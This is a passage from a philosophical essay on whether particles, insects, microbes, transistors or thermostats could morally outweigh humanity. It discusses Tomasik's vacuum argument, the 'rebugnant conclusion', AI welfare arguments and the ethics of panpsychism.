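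He also suspects that people care less about what is small or out of sight. If insect-sized devices on the floor ran human minds, he says, people might take care not to step on them. He is right that small size is a bad reason to ignore atoms, but that alone doesn't give us a good reason to care about them. Vinding, in *Reasons to doubt that suffering is ontologically prevalent*, agrees that nobody can definitively rule out suffering in fundamental physics but thinks there are reasons to doubt it.

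### Electrons that "avoid" each other

Even if particles have some minimal experience, it might feel neither good nor bad. Tomasik expects suffering as well because he treats "suffering" and "happiness" as graded categories, just like "consciousness". If consciousness has no clear lower limit, he sees no reason for suffering to have one. He accepts that the same reasoning implies that everything is slightly alive and slightly beautiful, and he quotes the researcher Luke Muehlhauser, who called Tomasik's view "pan-everythingism about everything". This makes the view consistent but less informative, because saying that an electron suffers slightly conveys little if it is also slightly alive and slightly beautiful.

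His more concrete reason is that when people apply mental words to physics, they often use words for wanting and avoiding, as when they say two electrons "avoid" each other. If nociception (the detection of harmful stimuli) means only noticing something and avoiding it, electrons do it in a very crude way. Photons carry the influence of one electron to another, and the second electron moves away.

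Tomasik isn't sure whether repulsion is any worse than attraction. He suggests that any net force on a particle might mean that it is dissatisfied with its state and is trying to change it. If attraction is good and repulsion is bad, the proton and electron in a hydrogen atom might be content together. If every force is a sign of dissatisfaction, all of physics is a kind of striving, which is close to how Schopenhauer saw gravity and electricity. No experiment could favour either reading, because the particles move in the same way on both. We have more evidence about animals, because an animal may accept a small pain to reach food but refuse a larger one. This gives some meaning to the claim that it dislikes what it avoids.

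### The almost endless vacuum

Someone who gives an atom much less than 10⁻⁷⁰ of a person's weight might seem to have escaped the conclusion. Tomasik replies with an argument about the far future:

1. Intelligent computation will come to an end. He generously lets it last 10²⁰⁰ years, the longest estimate he gives for the decay of all protons and neutrons.
2. Empty space will remain, and it contains energy, about 10⁻⁹ joules per cubic metre. On the usual picture, "virtual" particles keep appearing in it and vanishing again.
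3. If ordinary particles matter a little, virtual particles presumably do too.
4. If the universe expands and cools for ever, which cosmologists call the big freeze, these fluctuations go on almost without end. As a finishing line Tomasik takes the point at which one of them might start a new big bang, about 10^(10^(10⁵⁶)) years from now.
5. The years of vacuum therefore outnumber the years of intelligence by a factor of 10^(10^(10⁵⁶) − 200), and any weight above zero makes the vacuum dominate.

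His allowance for intelligent life is generous. In *A Dying Universe* (1997), the physicists Fred Adams and Gregory Laughlin estimated that protons would decay after roughly 10³⁰ to 10⁴⁰ years and black holes would evaporate after 10⁶⁰ to 10¹⁰⁰.

The figure for the new big bang comes from a 2004 paper by Sean Carroll and Jennifer Chen, *Spontaneous Inflation and the Origin of the Arrow of Time*. They considered a hypothetical field that can drive a burst of rapid expansion if it swings far enough from its resting value. Empty space with a constant energy has a tiny temperature, and the mass of a particle of this field is about 10⁵⁶ times larger in the same units. The typical size of the field's thermal swings shrinks exponentially with that ratio, and the chance of a large enough swing shrinks exponentially again as the typical swing gets smaller. The resulting probability is about 10^(−10^(10⁵⁶))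 for a small region of space and time, and the wait is roughly the inverse of this. Measuring the wait in years instead of seconds changes its exponent, 10^(10⁵⁶), by only about 7.

Ordinary small probabilities can't offset such a number. Even multiplying it by a probability of 10^(−10⁸⁰), which has about one zero after the decimal point for every atom in the observable universe, would leave it practically unchanged. Tomasik notes that the argument therefore also applies to people who think consciousness is all-or-nothing, provided they give a pair of virtual particles some chance of having it.

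But this argument depends on intelligent computation coming to an end. Tomasik allows that some "wacky scenario" might let it continue as long as the vacuum does, and by his own method he can't ignore the possibility. Someone who gives it one chance in a billion should expect, on average, at least a billionth as many years of intelligence as of empty space. The vacuum's immense duration then multiplies both sides of the comparison and cancels out. The vacuum dominates only if a year of its fluctuations matters more than a billionth as much as a year of intelligent life, and someone who gives particles a small enough weight can deny that.

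Treating the start of a new universe as the endpoint is also artificial, since the old universe would presumably continue. A single universe would have infinitely many years of vacuum and a finite period of intelligence. Tomasik gets a finite ratio by counting big bangs as they occur. There is one big bang for one long stretch of vacuum, then two for three, four for seven and eight for fifteen, approaching one big bang for every two stretches. He worries that the answer depends on how one takes the limit.

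The same fluctuations would occasionally assemble a working brain, with false memories, for a moment. Physicists call these Boltzmann brains. Tomasik estimates that the first would appear about 10^(10⁵⁰) years from now, so an astronomical number would appear before the next big bang. Even someone who cared only about human minds would therefore find most of them in the vacuum. This looks like a sign that the physics is wrong, because if nearly all observers were Boltzmann brains, people should expect to be Boltzmann brains. Tomasik added in 2015 that his preferred theory of how to reason about one's place in the universe avoids this problem, but he still thinks people should be very unsure about the underlying physics.

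### Whether anything happens in empty space

Carroll and Chen warned that their calculation might become irrelevant if dark energy, which drives the expansion of the universe, changes over time. Whether it does is still unsettled in late 2026. According to Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (2026), the final results of a 20-year galaxy survey don't quite fit the leading theory of cosmology. Lea (2026), in *Dark energy is still accelerating the expansion of the universe*, reported relief among astronomers that the acceleration was continuing. A few months later, Schilling (2026), in *Dark energy could be fading*, reported hints of a remote possibility that the expansion will reverse and the universe will collapse, which would end the vacuum era early.

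The most direct challenge comes from a paper Carroll himself co-wrote. Boddy, Carroll and Pollack (2014) argued in *De Sitter Space Without Dynamical Quantum Fluctuations* that an expanding universe with constant dark energy settles into a state in which nothing fluctuates over time. Physicists talk of fluctuations there because a particle detector in that empty space would click at random as it picked up heat radiation. But a detector has to start in a special, orderly condition, and in the far future there won't be any such detectors. Without one, the quantum state of each region stays the same.

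The word "fluctuation" can mean either the spread of results that a measurement would give or a change that actually takes place. The spread exists even in a state that never changes, and it has real effects, such as the Casimir effect, a force between metal plates in a vacuum. Boddy and colleagues rule out only the changes. Tomasik had the impression, though he wasn't certain, that their proposal eliminates all virtual particles after the big freeze. Strictly speaking, it leaves them in place as a fixed feature of the state, not as things that come and go. Someone could still attach moral weight to an unchanging state, but they would have to give up the picture of particles avoiding one another, which was the original reason for seeing suffering in physics.

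On this view a settled vacuum doesn't produce new big bangs either, and the number of Boltzmann brains is finite and probably small. But this result holds only if the universe has infinitely many independent quantum states. With finitely many, the universe must eventually return close to earlier arrangements, and the fluctuations come back. Boddy and colleagues also assume the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, and they expect theories in which quantum states collapse at random to allow real fluctuations.

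Tomasik responds that matter still vastly outnumbers minds in the short and medium term, and that physical activity will presumably continue for astronomically longer than intelligent computation, but he admits that the case is now "less of a slam dunk". Without an almost endless vacuum, giving physics a sufficiently tiny weight is again enough to stop it from dominating. Under strict expected-value reasoning, however, being 99 per cent sure that the vacuum goes quiet, or that the universe collapses, only subtracts 2 from an exponent of 10^(10⁵⁶). The new physics can therefore make a practical difference only to people who already refuse to let such remote possibilities decide the matter.

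He also thinks it reasonably likely that people live in a simulation. Its makers would probably save computing power by simulating minds carefully and physics only roughly. If so, there would be far less physics than there seems to be, though the makers' own universe would presumably still contain plenty of it.

### What Tomasik does with the conclusion

Tomasik treats his different moral outlooks like parties in a parliament, a model he takes from Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord, and gives each a share of his attention and money. He suggests that a plausible division is 10 per cent for the clear suffering of higher animals, 25 per cent for insects and similar creatures, 40 per cent for the digital minds of the far future, and 25 per cent for the most speculative cases, including physics. If he acted strictly on expected welfare instead, all his effort would go to physics.

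He says openly that the purpose is to avoid concluding that everything should go to "suffering neutrinos and gluons" without dismissing them altogether. He therefore accepts the conclusion in theory but does not let expected welfare decide what he does in practice. One reason is that different moral outlooks may share no common scale for comparing a human with a particle. Another is that the next discovery may overturn an argument based on tiny probabilities and vast stakes.

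He is also unsure whether anyone should promote the idea. He gives priority to reducing suffering, but most people don't. If they came to care about physics and decided that it contains more happiness than suffering, they might try to create more of it, which he suspects is easier than getting rid of it. He thinks a typical person would be about as likely to find net happiness in physics as net suffering. People who value existence or complexity for its own sake would have further reasons to expand it. But the most intelligent minds of the future may reach the idea anyway, and if people concerned about suffering discuss it first, they can influence how others think about it.

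The idea also complicates his view of space colonisation. He worries that settlers would create vast numbers of suffering minds in a universe that now has few. If ordinary matter already suffers, a civilisation able to reduce that matter's activity might do some good, but one that chose to increase it could do more harm than anything else intelligent beings ever do.

Tomasik says he feels a little empathy for a water droplet when he keeps in mind that he and the droplet are both collections of molecules that respond to their surroundings. He agrees that morality should come from what people deeply care about, though critics often assume that he reached his view by following an argument too far from such feelings. He denies that he is biting a bullet, since the implication no longer strikes him as counterintuitive. Elsewhere in the essay he is less sure, writing that his heart "does not fully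 embrace" the argument, which feels cold compared with the suffering of animals. Still, he mostly doesn't share the reaction of critics who call concern for droplets absurd.

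## The case for treating the conclusion as a refutation

Those critics believe that people matter more than droplets, microbes or logic gates, and they are surer of this than of any premises that imply otherwise. They therefore conclude that at least one of the premises is false. Searle used the same reasoning to reject the claim that thermostats have beliefs. A critic can reject the argument without knowing which premise is false, just as a reader can reject a proof that 1 equals 2 before finding the bad step.

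Until critics find the bad step, though, they can't tell what else they must give up. If the mistake is to treat atoms as candidates for sentience at all, the case for concern about insects is unaffected, but if it is to add up small harms, that case may fail too.

### Two ordinary premises

Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong show how little it takes to reach a conclusion of this kind. Their essay in the journal *Ethics* reviews three books, including Jonathan Birch's *The Edge of Sentience* and Sebo's *The Moral Circle*. For insects they need only an ethical premise, E1, and a scientific one, S1:

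- **E1:** The moral concern we owe to something is proportional to its capacity for good and bad experiences, such as pleasure and pain.
- **S1:** Many insects have at least a millionth of the average human's capacity for such experiences.

Classical utilitarians commonly accept something like E1, and the reviewers think S1 is a reasonable scientific view. A millionth of 10¹⁹ is 10¹³, so insects would outweigh humanity by about a thousand to one. The panel example uses the same figures but adds a 10 per cent chance of sentience, which cuts the ratio to a hundred to one.

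The panel is an objection to Birch, who wants assemblies of ordinary citizens to decide which precautions are proportionate when something might be sentient. The reviewers expect such assemblies to protect human interests whatever the evidence. No assembly would agree to demolish London to prevent the deaths of its insects, but the reviewers find nothing in Birch's principles that rules this out. They imagine a bolder Birch who keeps the principles, sees that human assemblies will always violate them, and calls for humanity's demotion. They suggest that this bolder Birch might have the stronger argument.

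In another case, a runaway trolley will either destroy a colony of ten million ants or kill a neighbour. On the panel's figures, the colony counts for exactly one human (10⁷ × 10⁻¹ × 10⁻⁶), so with one more ant, the calculation would favour saving the colony over the neighbour.

The reviewers, Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong, decline to say whether anyone should accept such results. In a draft from September 2025, they took "no stand on ponens vs. tollens", that is, on whether to accept the conclusion because the premises are true or reject a premise because the conclusion is false. The published version instead reports that they disagree. They do agree that the principles would demote humanity, a point equally useful to those who accept the conclusion and those who reject it. Readers for whom the absurdity of the result is not open to revision, they write, can infer that Sebo's principles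 are wrong somewhere.

The review also shows that rejecting utilitarianism wouldn't ensure that humans come first. Many people who aren't utilitarians think that anything able to deliberate consciously as well as a human deserves at least equal rights, and AI systems may soon qualify. But nobody thinks a logic gate deliberates, so this view doesn't put logic gates first. A person can therefore believe that humans may lose their priority and still find it absurd to put atoms ahead of them. This makes the task easier for critics of the argument about simple systems, who don't have to show that humans always come first.

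The argument about transistors also has weaker evidence behind it. It replaces S1 with a smaller claim about a larger class, that each transistor has a trillionth of a human's capacity. S1 has some biological support, though it sounds less modest. Sebo, who puts the chance that insects are sentient at 20 to 40 per cent, pointed out in an interview in Vox's *What's more likely to be sentient* (2026) that some insects become more sensitive after an injury and that bumblebees seem to play with wooden balls. Nobody has made comparable observations of transistors.

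### What Sebo accepts

Sebo accepts both of the conclusions he named. He holds that if ants would have more pleasure in total than humans, we should bring about the ants instead, other things being equal. Other things being equal, we should also prioritize microbes over larger animals if the microbes have more expected welfare, even if they almost certainly feel nothing. He thinks the real test for utilitarians is a being with perhaps a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of sentience, rather than one in ten. He suggests nematodes, tiny worms that have about 300 neurons each but are so numerous that they may have a large share of all the neurons on Earth.

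He expects people to find this implausible but gives their reaction little weight, because self-interest, bias towards their own species and insensitivity to large numbers would make the conclusion seem wrong even if it were right. These biases explain some of the resistance, but they don't obviously explain why people would find it just as absurd to put atoms ahead of elephants. No human interest is at stake there, although insensitivity to large numbers might still play a part.

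Sigal Samuel, who interviewed Sebo for Vox, called the rebugnant conclusion a reductio of utilitarianism, because biology has built humans to look after themselves. Sebo answered that every major ethical theory has some implausible results. He also compared insects to foreigners and future generations, whose interests together outweigh our own, although we may still give ourselves some priority. The comparison works for ants if ants are sentient. It is less helpful for microbes, because nobody doubts that foreigners can suffer, while it is doubtful that microbes can.

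He thinks utilitarians can avoid much of this in practice, at least for now. People know how to give humans good lives, whereas most insects die very young, so creating more of them might add more suffering than pleasure. Humanity's survival also matters for other beings, because only humans or their successors could one day give vast numbers of them good lives. And nobody yet has to choose between a world of humans and a world of ants.

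Sebo doesn't regard these grounds as decisive, because people may learn how to help small animals. If people knew nothing at all about helping microbes, they could leave microbes out of the calculation. But a very small chance of helping only reduces the expected benefit, and a large enough population can make up for that.

Sebo uses climate change to show how the problem could arise in practice. A warmer world might contain more small animals and fewer large ones, and if the small animals had most of the welfare, the effect on them would determine whether the change was good or bad in the short term. Sebo can still call climate change bad overall, because it endangers humanity and therefore the much larger populations, perhaps of artificial minds, that humanity might later create. He admits that this avoids one surprising conclusion by relying on another.

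### Why the reviewers find this unstable

Each of these practical grounds depends on facts that could change. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong note that Sebo wants to keep humans alive partly because they might later settle the galaxy and fill it with many more microbes or other happy beings. Sebo also thinks humans might have a duty to spend most of their resources on nonhumans once they can sustain doing so. The reviewers imagine one version of such a world, in which humans work as janitors on a planet covered with server farms that have a 1 per cent chance of hosting a hundred trillion blissful AIs. If each AI would count as much as a human, the farms have an expected weight of 10¹² people, or about a hundred times the present population.

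The reviewers also doubt that Sebo's mild advice for the present follows from his principles. If the interests of fish and insects vastly outweigh those of humans, then people are committing atrocities on an enormous scale. The reviewers compare advising people to give themselves a little less priority to telling a murderous slave owner to beat his slaves slightly less often. Sebo also says he shouldn't devote his life to the microbes in his body. Hardly anyone would disagree, but the reviewers can't see what in his framework justifies this, and they suspect he is partly trying not to lose his readers.

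The practical grounds also seem to give the wrong explanation of why people shouldn't sacrifice themselves for microbes. On Sebo's account, they shouldn't because it wouldn't work, or wouldn't work yet, but most people think it would be wrong even if it did. A utilitarian can reply that nobody has ever had to make that choice, so intuitions about it are unreliable. That is a fair reason to hold the intuition less firmly, but premises about microbe welfare are no better tested.

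### Whether the case for AI welfare admits thermostats

Arguments for AI welfare often start from a small chance of sentience, so critics can use the same reductio against them. Sebo argues in *The Edge of the Moral Circle* (2024) that anything with a one-in-a-thousand chance of mattering deserves at least minimal consideration. He also observes that chatbots, robots, plants and even microbes can, to some minimal degree, detect what helps or harms them and pursue goals, so they might have good and bad experiences if they are conscious. On McCarthy's account, a thermostat also detects a condition and has a goal. A critic can therefore ask why a small chance of sentience is enough for a chatbot but not for a thermostat.

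Without a threshold, the charge is harder to answer. A capacity for welfare can't be less than zero, so if nobody can be certain that it is exactly zero, its expected value is positive for every object. Philosophers say that such an argument proves too much, because it gives us no more reason to care about AI than about anything else.

The answer has practical consequences now that AI companies have policies on model welfare. Anthropic lets its Claude models end some conversations, and *The AI Welfare Movement's Uncertainty Principle* describes how the company departed from normal software practice when it retired Claude Opus 3.

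Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong raise a version of this objection to Birch. A liberal standard of evidence would include plants and bacteria, since some scientists argue that both are sentient. Birch sets those views aside as speculative, and the reviewers ask why he doesn't also call the theories he relies on for insects speculative, since they locate consciousness in the midbrain. They also question his use of behaviour as evidence of sentience. A crab may weigh an electric shock against the quality of its shell, but a chess program makes similar trade-offs between losing a bishop and controlling the board, presumably without feeling anything.

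Other critics compare AI systems with people and animals more than with thermostats. *Stephen Martin's Shortform* describes talking to people who disliked Anthropic's decision to let Claude end conversations. Some of them objected to taking precautions for a language model while doing too little for embryos, animals or the homeless. *Against "Model Welfare" in 2025* contrasts speculative concern for machines with the plain suffering of parents who were suing OpenAI over their teenage son's suicide. Someone could meet these objections by doing more for the neglected group. That response would not work against the thermostat objection, because the critic finds the idea of doing more for thermostats absurd.

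The essay against model welfare also points out that there is no evidence that language models get continuous feedback from their surroundings as humans do. A thermostat does get continuous, though very crude, feedback, so by this test alone it would be a stronger candidate for sentience than a chatbot.

Kaczmarek (2026), in *The Moral Status of AI and the Precautionary Principle*, gives better reasons for drawing a line. Animals have pain receptors and hormones that underlie emotion, while AI systems have neither, and the statistics of their training text can explain why chatbots write about distress. She accepts that this doesn't rule out feeling in machines, but argues that treating them as if they felt things is already doing harm by feeding some users' delusions and drawing care away from those who clearly need it. Thermostats have an even weaker case by her standards, since they don't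 even appear distressed. However, her comparison is mainly about which mistake is more likely, and she grants that neglecting a sentient AI could be the worse one, so her argument won't satisfy anyone who multiplies the likelihood of each mistake by its stakes.

Defenders of AI welfare can answer that they never relied on the mere possibility of sentience. According to *Does preventive digital minds governance require a ban*, they tend to doubt that current systems matter morally, and their work is largely about future systems that will have more of the markers of moral standing, such as a body or the ability to keep learning. A thermostat has almost none of these markers.

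Some arguments that mention a low probability use it only as a cautious minimum. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) discusses Emma, a computer emulation of a human brain. According to the paper, it would be reasonable to give at least a 50 per cent chance that Emma is conscious and has moral interests, and unreasonable to give less than a 1 per cent chance that her interests are comparable to an ordinary human's. The paper argues that even 1 per cent would be enough to make her treatment a serious matter. Nobody has shown that it would be unreasonable to give a thermostat less than 1 per cent. Advocates for insects have also grown wary of relying on numbers. In *Caring about Bugs Isn’t Weird*, one of them regrets having made the case sound like a "wild gambit" that depends on how many insects there are.

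These replies give good reason to worry about advanced AI before thermostats, but they don't prevent swamping. Weaker evidence only lowers *p*, and the number of transistors can make up for that. A defender of AI welfare also needs either a threshold below which probabilities don't count or a reason to think that *p* × *w* falls faster than *N* rises. Sebo leaves open whether a one-in-a-million chance merits consideration, and he takes seriously the possibility that microbes and current AI systems matter. He could also count thermostats without changing his priorities much, because there are too few of them for their total weight to come close to humanity's. Counting transistors would change his priorities far more, because there are so many of them.

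### Which premise to blame

In *Yayflies and Rebugnant Conclusions*, Schwitzgebel (2025) uses an imaginary insect from a novel by Ned Beauman to question classical utilitarianism. The yayfly is engineered to spend its few adult hours in bliss. Schwitzgebel gives yayflies a 0.1 per cent chance of sentience and supposes that, if sentient, each has a millionth of the pleasure of a human lifetime. He also supposes that the resources needed to sustain one person for a day could produce a hundred million yayflies. Over a human life, which he generously rounds up to 100,000 days, those resources would produce 10¹³ yayflies, with the expected pleasure of 10,000 human lifetimes. (He gives the total as 1,000, but his figures multiply to 10,000.) He invites anyone who thinks it wrong to prefer the flies to consider that classical utilitarianism may be mistaken.

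A reader replied under the post that rejecting classical utilitarianism isn't enough to avoid the conclusion, because people who merely think that promoting welfare is very important, and that more of it is better, will reach it too. Another reader wondered whether limits on aggregation could help, since the case resembles the old worry that ten thousand mild headaches could outweigh an hour of torture. Such limits would help with beings that each have very little at stake, but not with a tiny chance that transistors feel agony.

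Sebo lists other assumptions that a utilitarian could drop, though he would rather keep them. Two are that human and ant welfare are comparable and that people must always produce the best outcome. Without that duty, nobody would have to put microbes first, but a world given over to happy microbes could still be better than this one, which many critics find just as hard to believe. A third assumption is that we must consider every possibility, however improbable. Dropping it would block Pascal's bugging but not the rebugnant conclusion. Critics who want to block both must therefore reject two assumptions or find one that both arguments share.

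Both arguments treat sentience as the basis of moral standing. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong observe that if everything is conscious and some things still lack moral standing, consciousness can't be sufficient for it. *Artificial Persons* (2026) objects that the debate over sentience has hidden a more direct route to moral standing for AI systems. Qureshi and Wiblin report the philosopher Andreas Mogensen's view that beings with real desires might matter even if they experience nothing, and that a creature that experienced only faint sunlight might not matter at all.

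These proposals would affect thermostats differently. If moral standing were limited to persons, thermostats would lack it, but so would many animals. If desires were enough, thermostats might qualify more easily than before, because McCarthy had already attributed a goal to them. Mogensen's view excludes them only if a real desire requires much more than such a goal.

Other critics can object to the credences. Sebo gives microbes a very low probability of sentience instead of zero. McClelland (2026), in *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness*, distrusts such estimates altogether. He argues that their margins of error are too wide to show whether an AI system is above or below a threshold. He doesn't expect research to narrow them, because he thinks consciousness resists scientific explanation.

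McClelland proposes asking whether a system has states that would feel good or bad if it were conscious. He compares this to asking whether sharks experience colour. Biologists can know that they don't, without knowing whether sharks are conscious, because sharks lack the cells needed to tell colours apart. Likewise, if a thermostat has no states that would feel good or bad were it conscious, it can't suffer, and panpsychism could be true without making any difference. Tomasik, who sees a crude kind of avoidance even in electrons, would presumably reply that a thermostat in a cold room is in such a state.

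## Whether the simplest experience could be good or bad for its subject

McClelland's point about sharks also applies to particles, since electrons could have experiences that are neither good nor bad for them. Philosophers have only recently begun to ask what panpsychism implies for ethics. They have mostly discussed a version called Russellian panpsychism, named after Bertrand Russell.

### What physics leaves out

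An electron's mass makes it resist acceleration, and its charge repels other electrons. Physicists can measure both precisely, but the measurements only describe how electrons affect other things and respond to them. They leave open what mass and charge are in themselves. Russellian panpsychists propose that the answer is experience. On their view, an electron has some very simple experience, called a micro-experience, and this experience produces the effects that physicists attribute to charge.

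Gottlieb and Fischer (2024), in *The Ethical Implications of Panpsychism*, say that panpsychism is appealing partly because it promises a compromise between physicalism and dualism. Physicalists, who think everything is physical, argue that physical events have physical causes, which leaves nothing for a separate mind to do. Dualists, who think mind and matter are distinct, reply that nobody could deduce from the physical facts about a brain that it feels anything. Russellian panpsychists accept both points. They think experience can move bodies because it is the inner nature of matter, and that nobody can deduce it from physics because physics only describes how matter behaves.

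Micro-experiences then make up human experience, much as bricks make up a wall. Nobody knows how they could do this. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) describes this "combination problem" as the view's central difficulty. The philosopher Philip Goff, who later defended panpsychism, illustrated the problem with pain. If every particle in a brain feels slightly pained, the brain contains billions of slightly pained subjects, but nothing in their arrangement explains why there should be one more subject, the person.

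A weaker view, panprotopsychism, holds that particles have only the ingredients of experience. If so, an electron feels nothing and has no welfare, but the view's defenders still have to explain how conscious beings arise.

In *Do Electrons Dream of Electric Sheep?*, Goff considers a series of ever simpler creatures, much like Chalmers's. He imagines consciousness as a light that dims as the creatures get simpler and never goes out entirely, even in electrons. But a faint experience could be neutral for its subject.

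### Grey and Zero

Gottlieb and Fischer ask whether electrons would have moral standing, and then how much they would matter. They assume that any being that can fare well or badly (a "welfare subject") has moral standing. On the phenomenal theory, anything capable of any kind of experience is a welfare subject, whereas on the valenced state theory, only beings with pleasant or unpleasant states are.

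They test the theories on Grey, whose only possible experience is seeing a uniform, unchanging grey field. The phenomenal theory counts him as a welfare subject, but it is hard to see how his life could go well or badly. Gottlieb and Fischer reply that his life might contain something good after all. Some philosophers think that knowledge benefits people whether or not they enjoy it, and some think that having an experience is itself a kind of knowledge. If both are right, Grey benefits from seeing grey, and an electron benefits from any experience it has. This would give electrons moral standing, but no suffering for anyone to reduce.

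Lee (2025), in *Consciousness Makes Things Matter*, defends the phenomenal theory using a character called Zero, who also experiences only grey and has no capacity for knowledge or desire. Lee doesn't look for a benefit in Zero's experience, but argues that Zero has a welfare level of zero rather than no welfare level, just as a photon has zero charge while the number three has no charge value. Lee also imagines a spectrum of beings, from one who feels only pleasure to one who feels only pain, with Zero in the middle. Lee argues that it would be odd if Zero were not a welfare subject, since everyone else on the spectrum is.

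Lee may be right about how to classify Zero, but such beings can't outweigh anything, because their *w* in the formula N × p × w is zero. Even 10⁸⁰ of them would add nothing to the total. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) notes that philosophers dispute the further question of whether such beings matter for their own sake.

In *If Panpsychism Is True, Then What?*, Roelofs and Kuske (2024) discuss the intermediate view that a being matters if its experiences give it reasons to act, even if they feel neither good nor bad. On this view, a being with conscious goals could fare badly when it failed to reach them. But the only sign of either goals or pain in an electron is the way it moves.

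### From a broken leg to a particle

Gottlieb and Fischer think that Russellian panpsychists will find it hard to deny that electrons have pleasant or unpleasant experiences. They borrow two constraints from Patrick Lewtas's 2013 paper on what it is like to be a quark. Panpsychists should attribute no more experience to particles than is needed to explain human experience, and the explanation should have no gaps.

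Suppose Jane sees pink and yellow stripes in a sunset. If the experience of an electron in her brain were nothing like colour, nobody could deduce her experience from it, though the electron doesn't have to see a sunset. By the same reasoning, if she breaks a leg, her agony must follow from the micro-experiences that make it up and how they are arranged. Gottlieb and Fischer aren't sure how it could unless some of those micro-experiences were themselves pleasant or unpleasant.

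One response is to reduce unpleasantness to something else. Some philosophers say that a sensation is unpleasant because the person wants it to stop. Others say that pain hurts because it contains a kind of command. But most panpsychists adopt their view because they think reductive explanations of experience fail, so Gottlieb and Fischer see no obvious reason for them to accept one for unpleasantness.

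Morozov (2025) presents this as a dilemma in *The Normative Problem for Panpsychism*. If unpleasantness reduces to something else, panpsychism loses its advantage over physicalism. If it doesn't, then either particles have it, and how we treat them is a moral question, or it emerges unexplained in complex creatures, which is the kind of emergence panpsychists wanted to avoid.

Roelofs and Kuske weaken the first half of this dilemma by suggesting that unpleasantness might arise when experiences that are neither pleasant nor unpleasant combine in a particular way. They mention Freud's idea of raw excitations that the mind has to organise before the drive for pleasure can govern them. A panpsychist who accepts this suggestion explains unpleasantness in terms of other experiences, and can still insist that nobody can explain experience in terms of physics.

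A panpsychist can build the experience of a striped sunset from simpler experiences because it has parts. If unpleasantness, like redness, has no parts, it must already be among the simplest experiences. There is no agreed way to tell which experiences are basic. The philosopher Itay Shani argues that feelings are the most basic of all. Lewtas hoped to shorten the list of basic experiences by treating some as mixtures, for example orange as a mixture of red and yellow. Conscious Entities' *quark consciousness* (2013) objected that red and yellow paint make orange paint, but the experience of orange doesn't contain experiences of red and yellow.

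Particles might not have bad lives even if unpleasantness is basic. People feel pleasure as well as pain, so the reasoning about Jane's leg implies that particles also contain something pleasant, and it gives no reason to think they contain more pain than pleasure. Lewtas accepts that a particle could have several simple experiences at once. Such a particle might resemble Balanced, another of Lee's characters, who always feels a pleasure and a pain that cancel exactly and so has a welfare level of zero. Someone who thinks that suffering counts for more than happiness would still regard that life as bad.

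### What an electron's behaviour could reveal

Roelofs and Kuske also look for evidence in behaviour. Many panpsychists think a system's behaviour corresponds to its feelings, even though it doesn't explain them. Roelofs and Jeff Buchanan have argued elsewhere that people's ordinary judgements about kinds of experience they have had themselves are fairly reliable. Everyone has felt pleasure and pain, so if something doesn't act as though it feels them, it probably doesn't.

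But the repulsion between electrons fits pleasure as well as displeasure, as Tomasik's rival readings of it showed. Roelofs and Kuske think that people who accept the reasoning about Jane's leg can conclude that electrons always feel one or the other, though nobody can tell which. Anyone who doubts that reasoning, they suggest, can instead take the ambiguity as evidence that electrons feel neither, because their behaviour is too simple to fit either pattern.

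Lewtas's account of quarks makes their movements even less informative. As Conscious Entities explains, a thing without parts can't rearrange itself, so its experience can never change. If a quark had a pure experience of red, with no shape or meaning, it would have it constantly, whatever happened around it. If it felt a slight pain instead, moving away from its neighbours wouldn't relieve it.

Lewtas calls his view "mind-dust" panpsychism and allows that a quark's experience may have nothing to do with its mass or charge. He isn't a Russellian, so Russellians needn't accept everything he says about quarks. But an electron's charge is constant too. If that charge is an experience, the experience presumably never changes either, which counts against Tomasik's suggestion that a force on a particle might be a sign of dissatisfaction.

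These considerations are a reason to lower *p* for electrons, but not to zero, because an electron could have feelings that its behaviour doesn't express.

### A life as long as the universe

If electrons have good or bad experiences, we might expect each of them to matter very little. Gottlieb and Fischer consider two ways to justify this and illustrate them with a choice between sparing five humans and sparing 2,500 pigs from ten minutes of similar pain. Suppose the pain lowers each individual's welfare by five units.

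- **Lower status:** A unit of pig welfare counts for only a thousandth as much as a unit of human welfare. The humans' pain counts for 25 (5 × 5) and the pigs' for 12.5 (2,500 × 5 × 0.001).
- **Lower capacity:** Equal amounts of welfare count equally, but a pig has less welfare to lose. If each pig loses only 0.005 units, the totals are again 25 and 12.5.

We need a reason to give electrons a lower status than people, and one possibility is that people are irreplaceable. A new child can't make up for the loss of another, whereas a new rosemary bush can make up for the loss of an old one. But if people are irreplaceable because each has a point of view, then on the Russellian view electrons are irreplaceable too. If self-awareness makes people irreplaceable, infants may not qualify, but electrons might, because some philosophers think every experience involves some awareness of oneself. Gottlieb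 and Fischer therefore doubt that this approach will work. Attachments might provide a better reason, since infants soon form them and electrons presumably never do.

Gottlieb and Fischer conclude that electrons may have a greater capacity for welfare than any other kind of being, because that capacity depends partly on lifespan. In 2015 the Borexino experiment found no sign that electrons decay, and put their average lifetime at 6.6 × 10²⁸ years or more. An electron that has existed since the early universe is nearly 14 billion years old, or about 170 million human lifetimes of 80 years. If it has been conscious throughout and can feel one 170-millionth as much as a human at any moment, its lifetime capacity already matches a human's.

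That follows if we compare one whole life with another, but it doesn't make atoms any more likely to outweigh humanity. The formula measures *w* over the same period for both sides, and during 80 years of human life an electron also has 80 years of experience. Anyone who counts an electron's billions of years should also count all the people who live during them.

An electron may also not have a life history of its own. All electrons are exactly alike, and when two collide, physics provides no general way to say which is which afterwards. If there is no fact about which electron is which, it makes little sense to say that one of them has a single long life.

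Gottlieb and Fischer also doubt that anyone could know how to help an electron. Zakeri, in *What are the Ethical Implications of Panpsychism?*, agrees that particles could have moral standing without any practical consequences.

### Thermostats and visual cortices

Even if all particles are conscious, larger things made of them may not be. A thermostat might be a crowd of conscious particles with no experience of its own. Roelofs and Kuske explain that panpsychists disagree about this. Universalists think every object and every collection of objects is conscious, because they see no sharp and principled place to draw a line. Other panpsychists restrict consciousness to particles and living things, or to systems that bring information together in the right way. On these restricted views, each cell of a plant might be conscious while the plant as a whole is not.

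Freya Mathews, a panpsychist, includes all living things but leaves out machines. She argues that nothing matters to a guided missile, even though it may detect heat and explode on contact with its target, because it has no self to maintain and no ends of its own. The same is true of a thermostat.

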